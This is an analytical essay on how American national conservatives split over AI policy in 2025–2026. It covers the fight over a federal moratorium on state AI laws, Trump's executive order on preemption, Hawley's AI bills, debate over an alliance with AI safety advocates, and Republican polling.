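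Competition does make it less likely that one company will end up with all the power. But many safety advocates' arguments don't depend on one company pulling far ahead. If nobody knows how to control a very capable system, five companies with such systems are no safer than one, and competition may tempt each of them to cut corners. The models of summer 2025 could also hardly refute *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of a rapid take-off, because it predicted the take-off for 2027.

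In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic, an AI company known for warning about the technology's dangers, of "regulatory capture", by which he meant frightening governments into passing rules that would burden its smaller competitors. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied that Anthropic had praised much of the Action Plan and preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. He noted that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with revenues below $500 million.

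The exemption answers the charge about start-ups well, though a large company can still gain from rules that suit what it already does. The accusation doesn't apply to someone like Miller, who wants to shut down Anthropic's main line of work.

Sacks's critics pointed to his own interests. Public Notice's *The tech industry will come to regret its embrace of Trump* cited a New York Times finding that he had at least 449 stakes in AI-linked companies that his policies might help. Sacks denied any conflict of interest. The holdings are a reason to check his claims carefully, but they do not make the claims false.

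### Vance in Paris and in Rome

In March 2025, as Walter Russell Mead recounts, JD Vance told a summit sponsored by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that he was "a proud member" of both the techno-optimists and the populists, and that it was wrong to think the two must collide. The political scientist Henry Farrell was unconvinced, arguing in *The Reactionary Right is Not a Monolith* that when a politician repeatedly denies a tension, the tension is probably urgent.

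Vance gave his most optimistic speech about AI on 11 February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also anticipated Sacks's point about capture, saying that when a huge company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He promised populists at home that the administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker" path.

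Three months later, Vance spoke quite differently in an interview in Rome with Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the New York Times. Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and others, in which companies automate AI research while America and China race for the lead in AI. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves enslaved to Chinese AI.

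He was still fairly relaxed about AI's effect on jobs, and gave the example of bank tellers, whose numbers grew after the cash machine arrived. He worried more about what chatbots would do to young people's relationships. He thought the American government was not equipped to give moral leadership on AI, and hoped that Pope Leo XIV would provide it.

Vance's remarks in Paris and his answer to Douthat are easier to reconcile than they seem. In Paris he was warning European governments against regulating an industry that America led, while Douthat had asked him about an emergency. Vance never told Douthat that he wanted a pause, and he doubted that one would work because of the race with China, which is also a reason to build quickly. But "I don't know" was a concession from a vice president whose administration treated the race as one America had to win. Vance accepted that a pause might be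 desirable and presented the obstacle as a lack of trust between the American and Chinese governments, which Miller's proposed treaty would also have to overcome.

Some populists still grew impatient with Vance. In June 2026, American Compass recommended an account of Hawley's speech at its gala. The account described the speech as an implicit indictment of Vance's position on AI and his ties to Silicon Valley investors.

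### What reporters saw

Readers of a single report might have thought the conference was mostly about AI, or not about AI at all. Nguyen, who covers technology lobbying for The Verge, devoted her whole article to the quarrel. Joe Miller of the Financial Times covered the conference within a larger article on the president's base. The R Street Institute's *Maga vs AI* reproduces a passage in which Adam Thierer, one of the institute's free-market scholars, describes a "vocal and growing group of conservatives" who doubt that innovation does much good. A copy, Ars Technica's *AI vs. MAGA*, includes another person's warning that displacing lawyers, unlike displacing farm workers, would bring "a revolution".

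| Outlet | Prominence of AI | Who it quoted on AI or the tech right |
|---|---|---|
| The Verge | Whole article | Miller, Sankar, Ball, Toscano, Bovard, Bannon |
| Financial Times | Whole article, on Trump's base as well as the conference | Thierer and others |
| WORLD | Whole opinion column | Hawley, Bovard, Miller, Ball, Estes, Toscano |
| The Daily Signal | First of six "takeaways" | Bovard, Hawley |
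| UnHerd | A news item and a column | Hawley |
| Associated Press | Not mentioned | Nobody |
| The Argument | A passing mention | Hazony, Bovard |

The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, quoted no defender of AI. UnHerd's news item (2025) covered only Hawley's warning of a "caste system". Fred Bauer's column for UnHerd was the most even-handed. He called the struggle over technology "quieter but no less intense" than the one over foreign policy, and described it as a dispute between two ideas of independence. "Dynamists" such as Sankar want a nation that can out-build China, while "preservationists" want people to be free from Silicon Valley's distractions and rule.

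General political reporters paid more attention to Senator Eric Schmitt's speech on who counts as an American than to the split over AI. The Associated Press built its story around the speech, as did Tim Miller and Andrew Egger of The Bulwark, an anti-Trump conservative outlet. Their story, *GOP Senator Pushes "Heritage American" Caste System*, did list "tech futurists" among the movement's factions.

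The Verge's article circulated most widely among people who work on AI risk, and two of its claims need correcting. Its headline describes populists as calling for a "holy war against Big Tech", and Nguyen wrote that Geoffrey Miller had called for "a literal holy war" against AI developers. Miller's published text does not contain the phrase. He did call developers "apostates to our faith" and superintelligence evil, so the religious language is his own. But the measures he proposed are not literally a war, and his targets were people who build superintelligence, not all AI developers. Ball's "religious war" is the closest anyone in the article comes to the headline, and he meant it as a criticism.

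Nguyen also wrote that nearly half the panels were explicitly about technology. Littlejohn, in WORLD, counted two breakout sessions explicitly about AI. Technology is a broader subject than AI, and Nguyen may have included talks that covered it without naming it in their titles. Still, her figure looks high given that other reporters described sessions on Islamism, the Bible, same-sex marriage, asylum law, Israel and Iran.

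The size of the audience is also uncertain. Organisers reported 1,253 registrations, which the Washington Examiner's *NatCon 2025 boasts record-breaking registrations in first conference following Trump's second victory* (2025) compared with 1,058 in 2024 and 688 in 2021. The Argument's reporter saw perhaps a couple of hundred people at many of the plenary speeches, in a room with about 1,000 seats, and the Associated Press found the ballroom half full for Schmitt. These reports are compatible, because people register for three days and then skip speeches or go to smaller sessions. The applause Nguyen heard for Bannon may therefore have come from a minority of registrants, and nobody polled the rest.

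Most of the speakers who discussed AI distrusted the companies building it, but many people had come to the conference to talk about something else. Bovard, Hawley and Bannon all attacked the industry or its ideology from the main stage, and reporters found only a few people, chiefly Sankar and Ball, to set against them. Even so, it is only partly fair to say that "the conference turned against AI". It passed no resolution on AI, and its chairman asked the audience to honour its technologist allies. The word "turned" also suggests an earlier enthusiasm that most national conservatives never had, as they had spent much of the previous six years attacking Silicon Valley. Nor did the critics agree on what they opposed. Miller wanted a ban on superintelligence, whereas Hawley said that AI should "empower Americans".

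## Did the opposition to AI change policy or produce an alliance with AI safety advocates?

The populists won their clearest victory over the technology companies two months before the conference. On 1 July 2025, the Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. The White House has since tried to block state regulation by other means.

### The ten-year moratorium

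In May 2025, the House passed a version of the moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. The Senate was using a procedure reserved for budget matters, so its Commerce Committee made the ban a condition of receiving federal money. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, the committee's first text tied a ten-year pause to $500 million in new broadband funds. A state could have kept its AI laws by giving up its share.

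Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the provision the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies. David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported it. But Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors in signing a letter against it. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* also mentioned an appeal from parents whose children had died from online harms.

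Hawley and Bannon also opposed the moratorium. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) summarised the Republican dissenters' reasons as deepfake videos, jobs and states' rights. Extinction risk was not among them, although Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene wrote after the vote that "humans are safe for now".

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried that the moratorium would block state laws that protect children online. She and its main sponsor, Ted Cruz of Texas, agreed to cut it to five years and exempt some of those laws. The deal collapsed during a night of voting, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium, which passed 99–1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no.

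That margin overstates how much Republicans disliked the moratorium. Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Democrats were united against it and the Republican majority was slim, so a few Republicans could defeat it by breaking with their party.

### What Trump's order can and cannot do

Republican leaders tried again in the autumn, hoping to put preemption (federal action that overrides state laws or stops states from making them) into the annual defence bill. They gave up in early December, and on 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 instead. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), he told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

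In November, Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, had called preemption a subsidy to Big Tech. He said it would stop states from protecting children against predatory apps and from limiting data centres' demands on power and water. Shortly before Trump signed the executive order, DeSantis added that such an order cannot preempt state legislation, though Congress could. Bannon called the order unenforceable. Hawley wanted to leave the states free to act and opposed using the defence bill for preemption.

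DeSantis was right about the law. A valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state law, but a president cannot make a statute by executive order. Federal lawyers can sue a state, and a judge must then decide whether the state's law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. Courts can also block federal funding conditions that Congress did not authorise.

| Instrument | What it can do | What it cannot do | Position in late 2026 |
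|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | Direct federal lawyers to sue states, and withhold some broadband money | Repeal a state law | Signed December 2025 |
| White House legislative framework | Ask Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Bind Congress or the states | Published March 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission policy statement | Set out how the agency reads existing federal law | Preempt a state law by itself | Proposed July 2026 |
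| FRONTIER Act | Override state laws as far as its text provides | Have any effect until it becomes law | Pending in the House |

The order may still have had an effect, because states have to pay to defend their laws. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis had doubted the original law ever since he signed it, so the lawsuits were not the only pressure on Colorado.

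Trump did make one concession the populists had asked for when he told his advisers to exempt state child-safety laws from the legislation they were to propose. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, also spares state protections for minors. Blackburn had objected to overriding such laws in June 2025, and it is reasonable to credit her and her allies with part of the change.

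Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, in June 2026, would have preempted state laws for three years. Kelley reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

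The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the executive actions. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

Her version has better prospects after the midterm elections, because Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Athena Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard. Democrats may therefore be responsible for preserving the strong state laws that right-wing opponents of preemption want to keep.

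### Hawley's demands and his bills

Hawley had begun work on AI before he spoke at the conference. In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Hawley opened an inquiry the next day through the Senate subcommittee he chairs, and demanded drafts of the document and the names of those responsible. Meta said the passages were errors and that it had removed them. In September, after the conference, Hawley took testimony from parents who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths.

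His main bills correspond closely to what he asked for at the conference:

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main provisions when introduced | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Hawley and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | People could sue companies that train AI on their personal data or copyrighted work without consent | Introduced July 2025; not law |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | Developers of the most advanced systems would have to submit them to an Energy Department testing programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day | Introduced September 2025; not law |
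| GUARD Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | No AI companions for minors; age checks; criminal penalties for chatbots that solicit children sexually or encourage suicide | Committee approved it 22–0 in April 2026; no floor vote by June |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Hawley and Mark Warner (Democrat) | Large companies and federal agencies would report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department | Introduced November 2025; not law |

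None of the six AI bills that Hawley's office listed in June 2026 includes his most radical demand, that only people should drive cars and trucks. Every bill in the table has a Democrat as its other lead sponsor. Hawley reported a committee vote on only one, a bill about children, and every Republican on the committee voted with him. Even so, in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, Hawley (2026) complained that technology companies were pressing Senate leaders not to hold a vote on it.

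The Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to what AI safety advocates want, because its tests would look for systems that could escape human control. But Hawley did not argue for it in that article, which discusses jobs, data centres and children. He wrote that the most dangerous frontier of AI is "your child's bedroom", and he called AI a tool that people can use for good or ill. He began with Festus, Missouri, where the council approved a $6 billion data centre and voters then voted out every incumbent up for re-election. This case is more practical than his attack on transhumanism and gives people unfamiliar with Julian Huxley a reason to agree with him, but it offers less to someone who fears human extinction.

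### The dispute over an alliance

Safety advocates had been arguing about whether to seek such allies since the week after the conference. On LessWrong, Geoffrey Miller urged them to work with national conservatives, who had influence in Washington and shared their dislike of Sacks. He said people on the left had assumed Trump's supporters were too stupid to understand the subject, and so had not approached them and had shunned anyone who seemed to be on the right. He doubted that Anthropic would gladly hire an open Trump supporter, however able, for its safety team.

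One critic replied that the movement had repeatedly put loyalty to Trump above any principle, and that a large share of these allies would stop opposing AI if Trump decided it was good. The critic expected a chatbot that preached reactionary views to satisfy many of the others. The critic was willing to work with religious groups, such as the Catholic Church, which the critic trusted to be consistent. Another reader thought little could be learned about Trump's supporters from Miller, because he already belonged to the AI safety community.

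Miller was partly wrong about neglect. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, had started the Alliance for Secure AI earlier in 2025 to warn the public about advanced AI, and he sought conservative support for it. But the response to the next big appeal suggests that Miller's practical advice was good. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it, alongside leading AI scientists and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama.

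Signing the statement required little commitment, and the signatories did not have to agree on how to enforce a ban or what else to do about AI. But by signing, Bannon publicly endorsed something close to the policy Miller had proposed at the conference. Bannon's closing speech had focused on who controls the technology.

Other prominent conservatives took up the subject for different reasons. Tucker Carlson interviewed Sam Altman in September 2025 and pressed him on who decides the moral rules that ChatGPT follows, a question about power more than survival. Pope Leo XIV said after his election in May 2025 that he had taken his name partly because AI posed new challenges to human dignity and labour, as industry had in the time of Leo XIII. His statement gave Catholic conservatives a reason for concern that did not depend on Trump.

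### Trump against the "hoax"

Events in September 2026 directly tested the critic's prediction about Trump. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old employee of Anthropic, resigned because he thought the company was building something that could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, said Coxon was correct and put the chance of such a catastrophe above 10 percent. Days later Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026) reported that Altman, Musk and nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies supported the idea.

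Trump replied on 14 September that AI risk was a "HOAX" and that the country already had the only guardrail AI needed, a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The next day Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington.

Joe Allen also continued to dissent. On 9 September he debated Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, before a hard-right audience in Dallas, a few minutes before Trump went on stage elsewhere in the city. Allen called data centres an incubator for "algorithmic immigrants" that had already "invaded other companies". He also discussed children, schools and relationships, and said that billionaires were making decisions for people they had never consulted. Lonsdale compared AI to the railways and the Boeing 747, and suggested that Chinese propaganda was behind the complaints. Allen replied that part of the evidence for this was a report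 on 200 accounts that few people had seen.

Ben Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, thought Allen dominated the debate. That is one reporter's judgement of one evening, but Allen held a right-wing audience's attention while asking for government intervention. His complaints had little to do with a chatbot's politics. A conservative chatbot would still need data centres and could still replace workers or become a child's closest companion.

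So the critic was wrong about the movement's best-known opponents of AI, but more accurate about Republicans in office. Nicastro reported that congressional Republicans joined the Pentagon, Palantir executives and pro-Trump influencers in repeating the president's message. They argued that America had to beat China and blamed doubts about AI on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation and has supplied much of the money and staff for work on AI risk. Working openly with safety advocates is now a political liability for a Republican.

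Distrust of the companies can also lead conservatives to dismiss the warnings. Populists who think the companies lie about everything else have little reason to believe them about extinction. In September 2026, an Ann Coulter column linked beside The American Conservative's *TAC Right Now* (2026) argued that AI companies benefit from alarm about AI. Sacks had made a similar accusation against Anthropic.

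By December, the alliance had produced little in Congress. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm others without being instructed to, and allow the government to order limits on how fast capabilities grow. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the draft had one Republican backer. More Republicans may support it if it is introduced as a bill, but so far, far more of them have voted to keep chatbots from harming children than have supported slowing AI down.

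### What Republican voters told pollsters

Republican voters were more worried about AI than their party's leaders. Between 25 April and 5 May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Among Republicans, 79 percent chose the rules, compared with 88 percent of Democrats.

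The Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults between 9 and 15 June 2025 whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited, more concerned, or equally both. Half of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents were more concerned than excited, as were 51 percent of Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents.

Neither question was about superintelligence. Gallup's wording combined safety with data security, so a voter afraid of identity theft would give the same answer as Miller. The polls also didn't measure how much voters care. A Republican can prefer strict rules for AI but, because of immigration or taxes, still vote for a candidate who opposes them.

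In the summer of 2026, Ehrett (2026) wrote in *The Tech–Trad Alliance* that the public and its government could hardly be further apart on AI. He cited a survey from Toscano's Institute for Family Studies, which found that Trump voters in Republican states opposed accelerationism, the view that AI should be developed as fast as possible. The institute campaigns on the issue, but its finding is consistent with the earlier polls. Ehrett concluded that the alliance between the technology industry and social conservatives had already collapsed because they disagreed about what a person is. He also concluded that the industry had kept control of policy.

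The division only partly follows the split between populists and the party establishment. Nicastro (2026), in *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, placed DeSantis and Governor Spencer Cox of Utah, both fairly conventional Republicans, among the sceptics with Hawley. He also found the sceptics' proposals sometimes vague, especially on jobs, where protecting workers from automation is hard to reconcile with what most Republicans believe about business.

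### The 2026 conference

The Edmund Burke Foundation appears to have held no American edition of the conference in 2026, which left national conservatives without a large American gathering of their own at which to argue about AI. It met in Jerusalem in early October, its first conference in Israel. Shusteris (2026), in *What Israel should learn from the National Conservatism Conference*, wrote that the conference aimed to build a coalition between Israel and Western national conservatives, based on sovereignty, the traditional family and strong borders. Speakers angered many of Israel's supporters by warning that young Republicans would not back the country unconditionally. Mohammadi (2026), in *NatCon's pro-Israel conference hides a deeper split on the Right*, described a movement divided over Israel and an unpopular war with Iran.
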